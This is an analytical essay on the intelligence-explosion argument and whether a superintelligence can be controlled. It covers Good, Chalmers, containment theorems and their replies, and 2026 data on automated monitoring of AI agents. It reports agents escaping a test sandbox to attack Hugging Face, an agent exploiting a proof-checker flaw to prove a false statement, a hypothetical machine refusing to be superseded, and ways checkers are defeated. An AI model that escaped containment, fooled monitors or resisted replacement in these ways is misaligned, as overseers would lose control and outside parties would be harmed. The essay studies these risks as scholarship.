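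Good considered the cost of building an ultraintelligent machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, because making human brains the usual way was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He gave no calculation for this figure. It seems to rest on the same assumption as the step from the baby to the baby Newton, that intelligence rises steeply with size once a machine is near the human level.

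Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100,000 million, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make people redundant.

Good left his earlier reservations out of the chapter's conclusions. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". He did not repeat the condition that the machine be docile.

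### "Docile enough"

Without the proviso, the paragraph is a promise that people will build one machine and never have to invent anything again. The proviso makes that promise depend on the machine's cooperation. If the machine doesn't cooperate, people will need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and will have to make that invention without the machine's help.

The proviso applies only to the promise that the machine would be the last invention people need make. Good thought the intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence behind whether or not the machine was docile. Later writers have often quoted the paragraph without its last clause, as Barrat complains. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the best-known philosophical analysis of the argument, ends his quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop in place of Good's comma.

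Asking the machine how to control it is circular. People want a method of control because they cannot be sure that the machine will do what they want, but they can rely on its answer only if it already does what they want, at least by answering honestly.

There may be two ways out of this circle that do not rely on the machine's word alone. First, people might be able to check a proposed method even if they could not have thought of it, as a mathematician can check a proof that she could not have found. Second, it might be enough for the machine to be docile at the start, while it is still weak, if people can use that time to learn a method that will keep working when it is stronger.

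Good's other remarks make the second of these doubtful. In the same chapter he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also returned to a story he had alluded to in 1962, about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, because the machine could improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. But instructions for controlling the original machine might then be useless, so Good's answer to the selfish machine might undo the solution to the control problem.

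Barrat takes the proviso to mean that Good did not believe people would know how to control such a machine unless it told them. This is the natural reading of the 1965 sentence, but it fits Good's earlier texts less well. In 1959 he wanted people to give the machines the right aim, and in 1962 he wrote of motivating them properly, both of which people would have to do first. He did not explain in 1965 why he had stopped mentioning this earlier requirement. It may still best explain the proviso, because a machine successfully given the aim of serving people would also be willing to tell them how to control it.

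### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's 1965 chapter opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not list the dangers he had in mind, although he mentioned problems "created by microbes and men". Barrat suggests he meant the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and connects the sentence with Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where machines had helped defeat a mortal enemy.

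In 1998 Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. He wrote a biographical note for the occasion in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In the note, as Barrat quotes it, Good said he had written the opening sentence of his 1965 paper during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He also compared people to lemmings.

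This was a major change of mind, and it astonished Barrat, who had counted Good among the optimists. But Good had never thought the outcome was safe. In 1959 he had named extermination as one of two possible results, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. In 1998 he changed his view of which result was more likely, and he no longer trusted people to do anything about it. The only evidence for this change is a short note that Good did not develop and that became public through Barrat. Virginia Tech reprinted Good's 1965 chapter as a technical report in 2005 with its first sentence unchanged, but a reprint would probably have kept the original wording anyway.

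Good's "We cannot prevent" is the closest that any of the four early writers came to claiming impossibility, but his reason was not mathematical. He thought that rival countries would each build the machines for fear that the others would do it first, just as Butler's manufacturers had to buy better engines. If that rivalry is the only obstacle, an agreement between the countries would make prevention possible. Good had proposed an international owner for the machines in 1962, but the 1998 note suggests that he had given up hope of one.

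Chalmers found the same reasoning at the West Point military academy, where he asked cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because this would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

### Chalmers's premises

Good's paragraph begins with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. Chalmers set out the whole route to it. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, and each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes:

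1. AI will exist "before long".
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will also follow "soon after".
4. Therefore AI++ will exist "before too long".

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Good's 1998 note amounts to a claim that deliberate prevention will fail.

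To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. For the second premise, he argued that engineers will probably reach AI by a method they can extend. For example, they can give a learning program a better learning rule or more training. Sexual reproduction, the usual method of making human intelligence, is not extendible in this way, because improving the sex does not make the children more intelligent.

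The third premise is Good's. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it should be able to create a system, AI₂, more intelligent than anything AI₀ could make, including AI₁. AI₂ can then create AI₃, and so on. After enough steps, if they are large enough, the result is AI++.

Good's argument depends on something like what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good never stated this assumption, and most of the serious objections concern it.

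### Whether intelligence is one thing

Good and Chalmers both write as if intelligence were a single quantity, like weight. Many psychologists believe that a general factor underlies people's different mental abilities, but others think there are only the separate abilities. Even if the factor exists in people, it might not exist in machines. A machine might keep getting better at designing computer chips without improving at anything else.

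Chalmers replied by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only some capacity, G, that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G. Programming ability is a plausible candidate, since good programmers can write programs that write programs. If people can make systems with more G than they have themselves, G will grow from one system to the next. The growth matters only if G is connected with some capacity H that people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. The connection may be indirect, as when a better programmer is no better at science but can write a program that is.

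This reply answers the objection as stated, because the argument no longer mentions a single scale. But it replaces an assumption about intelligence with a factual question about machines, and Chalmers acknowledged that how closely such capacities go together is an open question. The answer matters for control, because an explosion in the ability to persuade people or break into computers would be much more dangerous than one in chess.

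A second difficulty is that the result can depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. For example, machines that score 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on one scale would score 2, 3 and 4 on a logarithmic scale, so growth that seems explosive on the first scale is steady on the second. He answered that the measure must agree well enough with ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent. In practice it is safer to measure how much useful research a machine does in a month.

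### Whether each step is smaller than the last

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% increase in intelligence might produce only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows how much the capability reached after a number of generations depends on the size of the later gains. The first machine has a capability of 1, the machine it designs is 10% better, and each later gain is a fixed multiple, *r*, of the one before. In Chalmers's example, *r* is 0.5.

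| Each gain as a multiple of the last (*r*) | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 4.36 | 134 |

When *r* is 0.5, progress practically ends after five generations, at 21% above the starting point. When *r* is 0.9, progress lasts longer, but capability never reaches 2.7 times the starting point. If *r* is exactly 1, capability grows like money at compound interest, and if *r* is 1.1, the growth itself speeds up. The first generation alone can't distinguish the four cases, because every machine in the first column is 10% better than its designer. All four cases satisfy Good's premise that the machine can design a better machine, but whether an explosion follows depends on *r*, which Good did not discuss.

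Speed does not change this. Suppose that the first generation takes two years and that each machine works twice as fast as the last, so the next ones take a year, six months and so on. All the generations together then take less than four years. With *r* at 0.5, though, the machines only reach 1.21 sooner. They would be thinking very fast by then, and Chalmers argued that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Wiener would have agreed that this is enough to threaten human control, since his argument about time depends only on the machines' speed.

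Chalmers also expected high returns because, among people, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in results. His example was that Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. But this is one selected example, and Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine Good's claim more systematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They quote his "unquestionably" and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Their measure is an elasticity, which here is how many percent faster researchers improve the technology when its level rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and everything else held fixed. Growth speeds up by itself if the elasticity is above 1, stays steady if it is exactly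 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

For example, suppose a technology becomes twice as efficient. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers now find improvements 1.41 times as fast (2 to the power 0.5), but because the technology is already twice as efficient, its growth rate has fallen by about 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, improvements come 2.83 times as fast and the growth rate has risen by 41%. Slowing down in this sense is milder than the stalling in the table, because a technology may keep growing forever at a falling rate.

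Studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, put the elasticity well below 1. In those industries progress has continued because firms and governments kept hiring more researchers. This is evidence against proportionality, but the machines of those industries did not do the research. AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities, and the condition for growth that speeds up by itself becomes

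(return on existing algorithms) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research) > 1.

If the three numbers were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total would be 0.8 and growth would slow down. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, the last number would be 1.6, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up. Growth can slow again if the machines do only some of the work and people, chips or data become the bottleneck.

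### Machines that do AI research in 2026

In 1965 nobody could measure any of this. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research at the companies that made them, and the companies had begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that on a test of reproducing the results of published papers from their code and data, AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

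Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a more direct measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index rates research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" is AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at AL5.

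According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and arranging them in 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Claude models therefore assessed Claude, and Anthropic, which published the result, sells those models. Generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

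*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that a high share would not show that Good's explosion had begun, either. In a sustained process, each cycle's improvements must add to the capacity for further improvement, and greater participation by AI does not demonstrate that. The index tracks who designed the next machine, but it does not measure the table's *r*.

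Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the return. They measured AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found that growth would sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own. By that estimate, there was no self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026. They stressed that both the data and the model were very uncertain and that the return appeared to be rising, so they did not rule out it crossing the threshold soon.

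Newer evidence points to faster progress. On 5 November 2026 the research group METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says the result was development at around twice the speed of a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

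METR's result is closer to Good's expectation than anything Cunningham and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether growth would speed up with no more staff or chips, while METR compared the actual pace in two periods, and staff and chips also increase in a growing industry. A single doubling also fits several rows of the table.

According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz says the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. There is some sign of a bottleneck in Anthropic's own account, which The Decoder describes as saying that human code review had become the slowest step at the company.

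Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, and he reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. His reason for secrecy is competition, which Good had blamed in 1998. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, which does not fit Good's comparison of people to lemmings.

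The figures from September also bear on Good's proviso, because they show how far people already depend on automatic systems to monitor AI. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 went to a person.

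Nobody at Anthropic could read a billion decisions, so some arrangement of this kind is necessary at that scale. It avoids the circle in Good's proviso as long as the people who run the monitors understand them and can test them, for example by planting bad actions to see whether the monitors catch them. Such testing becomes much harder with an ultraintelligent machine. By Good's definition, the machine surpasses every person at every intellectual task, which would include thinking of actions that neither the testers nor their monitors had foreseen.

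## The attempted proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained

Good wrote in his 1998 note that people could not prevent machines from taking over. He blamed rivalry between countries, which an agreement could in principle end. Six computer scientists later offered a mathematical reason that no agreement could remove. They argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) that containing a superintelligence is "in principle, impossible" because of limits on what any program can compute. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version in January 2021 (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The revision keeps the proof and the title, but it claims only that "total containment" is impossible and adds a paragraph on approximate solutions.

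### What the paper means by containment

Alfonseca and colleagues took their idea of superintelligence from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom had divided methods of controlling it into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by isolating it in a "box", running it on poor hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that suit people. Alfonseca and colleagues repeated his doubts about these methods. A system that can communicate may persuade people to release it, while complete isolation loses the benefits of building it. They then supposed that people had solved these problems and could write a perfectly reliable control strategy as a program, and asked whether it could work.

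The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one that has a program R, receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output, R(D). The program must be able to simulate a universal machine, which means it can run any other program. The machine is containable if some control strategy blocks its action whenever there are grounds to expect R(D) to hurt people, and "allows it otherwise".

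Those last three words make the definition much more demanding than the everyday meaning of containment. A prisoner who never leaves his cell is contained in the everyday sense, but under this definition the guard must also let him out for every harmless errand. A strategy that blocks everything therefore fails to contain the machine.

The authors did not define harm. They assumed that the machine's language includes a command, `HarmHumans()`, that harms people and takes a finite time. They then split containment into two programs. One decides whether running R on D will harm anybody, and the other uses the answer:

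```
control(r, d):
    if harms(r, d) returns "yes":  block r
    if harms(r, d) returns "no":   let r run on d
```

This is stricter than the definition in words, because `harms` must always be correct, while the definition refers only to "a reason to predict" harm. Under the definition in words, a checker could let the machine act after a thorough search found no such reason, even if harm followed.

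### The reduction

Suppose that someone has written `harms`, and that for any program and any input it always finishes and always returns the right answer. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They did this by building a program that first runs an arbitrary computation and then does harm:

```
halt_harm(t, i):
    run t on i
    harm_humans()
```

Here `t` can be any program and `i` any input. Running `t` hurts nobody, because the theory treats it as a computation with no contact with the outside world. So `halt_harm` harms people if `t` stops on `i`, and otherwise never reaches its second line. A solver for the halting problem now takes only one more instruction:

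```
halts(t, i):
    return harms(halt_harm, (t, i))
```

Let `t` be a program that subtracts 1 from its input until it reaches 0 and then stops. Given the input 3, `t` stops after three subtractions, so `halt_harm` reaches its second line and does harm. The checker `harms` therefore returns "yes", and `halts` correctly returns "yes" too.

Now let `t` be a program that keeps adding 1 to its input. Starting from 3, it goes through 4, 5, 6 and so on. The harmful command never runs, so `harms` returns "no" and `halts` correctly returns "no". For this to work, `harms` must return its answer in a finite time, even though `t` runs forever.

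The same reasoning works for every `t` and `i`, so `halts` would always be right. No such program can exist, so `harms` can't exist either.

Any programmer could write a checker that handles these two examples. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reuses the reduction with a much harder example. Here `t` searches the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's unproven conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. With this `t`, `halt_harm` is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. A perfect harm checker would therefore settle the conjecture, along with every other open question that can be expressed as whether a search ever ends.

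According to the paper's summary, strict containment would require simulating the superintelligence. The proof does not depend on that claim, and it rules out checkers that analyse a program's text as well as those that run it.

In this paper, loss of control means that no program can decide correctly, in advance and in every case, which of a machine's actions to permit. The theorem does not address whether people could switch the machine off.

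### Recognising a superintelligence

The authors also argued from Rice's theorem that, since some programs are superintelligent and others are not, no method can determine in every case whether a program is superintelligent. They concluded that people "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

This argument is weaker than the one about harm. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how fast it does so. A program that needs a billion years for each brilliant answer computes the same thing as one that needs a second, but only the fast one would be a superintelligence in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which builds on the paper, likewise concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Also, nobody needs a test that works on every possible program. People find out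 how good a chess program is by playing against it. A program could lose on purpose, but that is a problem of deception and has little to do with undecidability.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021) illustrated how hard containment would be in practice by comparing it with a puzzle about very small machines. A busy beaver is a machine with a given number of internal states that starts on a blank tape, prints as many symbols as any such machine can, and then stops. No program can decide in every case whether a machine is a busy beaver. According to the paper, mathematicians at the time knew the answer only for machines with fewer than five states. The five-state record was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 machines were still unresolved. The paper argued that checking a superintelligence for harm must be harder still.

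But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case by working through the remaining machines and proving that none beats the record. People can thus solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, although each further case may need new ideas. The 2021 paper similarly notes that the puzzle is solvable for any given number of states but that the method must become more complex as the number grows.

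### Being able to run any program

Because the theorem is about all programs and not specifically about superintelligence, as the paper's title is, Alfonseca and colleagues needed further assumptions to connect the two. They assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine and that its input, the state of the world, includes everything such a machine could run. They supported this with Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". They then treated the superintelligence as including all programs and concluded that nobody can contain it.

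This would follow for a machine that ran every program it received and let each one act freely on the world. Its input might be `halt_harm` with some unknown `t`, so no checker could be right about all its inputs. But a machine that can run any program need not run every program it receives, or give full powers to those it does run. A web browser, for example, runs programs from strangers but is designed to keep them away from the user's files. The proof itself relies on this distinction, because `t` does no harm while it runs in isolation.

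Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made a similar objection in February 2021, after the paper had attracted a lot of press attention. In their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, they pointed out that a person could also carry out any program with pencil and paper. But people have reasons for what they choose to work out, and being able to carry out any program hardly makes them unpredictable in principle. Engineers could likewise design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The researchers compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. They added that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice, which they considered a great potential source of risk.

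The 2026 paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* is open to the same objection. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But those theorems show only that no method can predict the behavior of every program in a large class, and a particular powerful model could still be predictable.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accepted that engineers can verify programs from highly restricted classes, such as those for train scheduling. But they thought such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. For those, they thought it would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input.

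The paper's title depends on this claim about engineering, which the paper does not prove. Some restrictions would barely reduce a system's usefulness. A program that designs a vaccine, for example, does not need to be able to run forever, so its owners could stop it after a year, and a program with a fixed time limit always stops. However, the assumption describes fairly well what people were building by 2026, when AI agents were writing and running their own programs, often with access to the internet. It may be possible to build a superintelligence that runs only verified programs, but people may not choose to.

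### Refusing whatever cannot be verified

A checker can also avoid the theorem by rejecting any program it cannot prove harmless. Linux does this with small extension programs, which run inside its core only if an automatic verifier can prove them safe.

Such a verifier does not have to follow every run to its end. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that a proof of safety usually rests on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out harm. Suppose a program starts at 0, adds 2 forever, and would do harm if it ever reached 7. The starting number is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd, so the program is harmless. Watching it run could not establish this, because it never stops.

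Some harmless programs will still fail to get approval. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program written to defeat its own checker:

```
contrary():
    search for a proof, acceptable to the checker, that contrary is harmless
    if the search succeeds:  harm_humans()
```

If the checker ever accepted a proof that `contrary` is harmless, `contrary` would find that proof and do harm, so the checker would have approved a harmful program. A checker that never approves a harmful program therefore never accepts such a proof, and `contrary` searches forever without doing harm. The checker has then failed to approve a harmless program, which is a mistake by the paper's standard. But this mistake harms nobody, and the only loss is a program that had no use.

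A checker that must sometimes be wrong can still stop every harmful program, if it refuses whatever it cannot verify and so makes all its mistakes by blocking harmless ones. People naturally assume that it must sometimes let something dangerous through, and Alfonseca and colleagues encouraged this in 2021 when they wrote that the best people can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate when deciding if a machine is harmful". That rate counts both harmful programs allowed and harmless programs blocked.

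Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, gave another reason for pessimism in the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He feared that people would not know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the program "unusable". A time limit solves this, because operators can refuse any program that the checker has not finished analysing by the deadline.

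Pérez-Acle used small programs to test how much useful work such a checker would block. He examined all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and in 98.2% of cases, methods that were never wrong could tell whether the program was safe. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of the unsafe ones. But random programs are a poor guide to what a superintelligence might write, especially if it wanted to get past the checker. When Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat particular checkers, every checker that was quicker than running the program to its time limit failed. He concluded that checkers rarely have difficulty with ordinary programs but always do with programs written to defeat them. A cautious checker would still be safe against hostile programs, because it could refuse them all, but if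 it refused most of what a superintelligence proposed, the system's owners would be tempted to relax the rules.

Using a cleverer AI as the checker doesn't remove the limit. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), by Panigrahy and Sharan, extends a similar limit from halting to harmful behaviour, for AI systems that are themselves well behaved. Kang and Kim prove a related result about searching for flaws. Suppose an AI proposes ways to break a program, a second program tests each one, and the search declares the program safe if a set number of attempts all fail. A better AI finds more of the flaws, but any such search will still wrongly declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe.

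### Machines that always stop

The most direct answer to the paper came from Brazil in May 2025. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accepted that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, which they defined as all its outputs meeting a given standard. But they argued that instead of checking arbitrary AIs, engineers should start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of them aligned.

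Their main proposal is that AI systems should always stop. Many neural networks already do, because producing one output takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If the input is also limited to L bits, an engineer could in principle test all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs and judge every output. This is impractical even for short texts, since 100 characters at 8 bits each give L = 800, and 2<sup>800</sup> has 241 digits.

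So Melo and colleagues suggested checking each output as it comes. A judge, which is a program that returns "yes" or "no" for a given input and output, approves it or replaces it with a safe one. With a time limit, the arrangement looks like this:

```
filtered(i):
    run m on i for at most k steps
    if m has stopped and judge(i, output of m) returns "yes":  return that output
    otherwise:  return a reply that the judge accepts
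```

The filter can contain the program from the proof if the program can affect the world only through its output. Let `m` be `halt_harm` with the count down from 3. The program stops and outputs the command to harm people, the judge rejects that output, and the filter returns the safe reply. If `m` contains the endless count instead, the filter cuts it off after k steps and returns the same reply. The filter does not need to determine in advance whether the count will end, and the theorem shows only that no procedure can always determine this.

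The filter needs a safe reply for every input, and there may not be one. The autopilot of an aircraft about to land, for example, cannot safely do nothing. The filter also judges one output at a time, and a series of harmless-looking steps may add up to something harmful. Melo and colleagues discussed a version of this problem. A language model that stops after each reply may still run forever if an agent program keeps calling it in a loop, and the judge's verdict on each reply does not cover the whole system. They therefore wanted a counter, or something similar built into the model, to force the system into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that human experts could examine one by one.

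They also claimed that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, which needs a qualification. Consider a program that does harm on input n only if `t` has stopped within n steps:

```
delayed(n):
    run t on i for n steps
    if t has stopped by then:  harm_humans()
```

This program stops on every input because it never runs `t` for more than n steps. But whether it does harm on at least one input depends on whether `t` ever stops, which is the halting problem again. So knowing that a program always halts is enough to decide whether it can do harm only if the possible inputs are also limited, as they are in the paper's example with L bits.

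Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a goal that includes a penalty for time. Its utility would be the reward for the state it reaches minus a penalty that keeps rising until no reward could outweigh it. This is less reliable than a counter because it works only if the system pursues its assigned goal, and they were worried about systems that don't.

They did not claim to have solved alignment. Halting only makes it possible to check a system, and the system may fail the check. They acknowledged that the hardest part is writing the judge.

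Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects their answer. He accepts that people can verify one finite system that always stops. But he defines an artificial general intelligence as a system that can run any program and keep rewriting itself, so a certificate for one version would not cover the next. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. In his view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. Having a second general AI supervise the first would not help, because the second would need a supervisor too.

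Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, like the one it supports, requires a method that works for every system. People could refuse any change they cannot verify, or they could put the judge outside the part the system can rewrite. The system could then change a great deal while its outputs still passed through the same filter. He allows for such measures but describes them as sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. His disagreement with Melo and colleagues is therefore mostly about whether a system under such restrictions still counts as general.

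Real computers have finite memory, so in principle they also fall outside the theorem, but this helps only with very small systems. Melo and colleagues suggested limiting a system to about 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities. A computer that checked 10<sup>18</sup> of them per second, which is about as many simple operations as the fastest machines can do, would need two weeks, and each further bit of memory would double the time. Pérez-Acle shows that, for programs limited to a given number of steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly that many steps on some of them, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program. It must also have more memory than the programs it checks, give or take a fixed amount.

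### Harm and the world outside the program

The proof treats harm as a command in a programming language. No real system has a command called `HarmHumans()`, and whether an action harms anyone usually depends on the circumstances. Opening a valve may irrigate a field or flood a village. Someone who knew which valves a program would open, and when, might still not know whether the program was dangerous. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in his own proofs is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

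The checker in the proof receives the state of the world as part of its input, which no real checker could have. This weakens the theorem as an argument for the claim in the paper's title, but it is bad news for anyone who wants to contain a superintelligence. Real checkers would fail for lack of knowledge long before they reached the limits of computation, even if the halting problem could be solved. Wiener's account of the monkey's paw, which Alfonseca and colleagues quote at length at the end of their paper, describes a similar danger, since the father's wish would have been harmless in other circumstances.

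The same gap affects proofs of safety. Kang and Kim list four conditions for trusting such a proof: the program that checks it must work correctly, the logical theory behind it must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the mathematical model must match the system that people actually use. As an example of the first condition failing, they cite Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs. In 2026 its developers repaired several faults in its core, one of which an OpenAI agent had exploited to prove a false statement. If an AI writes the proofs of its own safety, a fault like this would let it get a false proof past the checker.

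Kang and Kim's example of a mismatch with the real world is more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents got out through its package registry, the only component with even limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor stops only what passes through it, and the agents' route did not pass through one.

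They treat the breach as an instance of Turing's theorem, because no finite series of tests can establish that a system has no way out. That is a fair description of testing, but the theorem did not make this breach inevitable. The breach involved particular flaws in one system, and nothing in the theory of computation prevented the engineers from finding those flaws first or cutting the connection.

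## Roman Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

The containment theorem rules out one tool, a program that correctly judges every other program. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) made the much broader claim that no method will let people fully control a superintelligence, because no safe design for one exists. He repeated the main arguments almost unchanged in a journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and returned to the subject in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

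Yampolskiy complained that researchers were trying to control advanced AI without having shown that control is possible. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, who distinguished two uses of "impossible". The word can mean that somebody has a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or only that somebody can't see any way to do the thing. Yampolskiy wanted to establish the first kind of impossibility, so his argument should have a defined task, a defined class of methods and stated assumptions, as any impossibility proof must.

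The task, as Yampolskiy defines it, is for humanity to "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He set out to show that no system can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. He considered only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who can handle that case can handle the easier ones. This is true, but even if nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence, people may still be able to control many weaker systems. He accepted that they can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, and left the cases in between for later work.

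### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy divided control into four kinds, based on how an AI responds to an order. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

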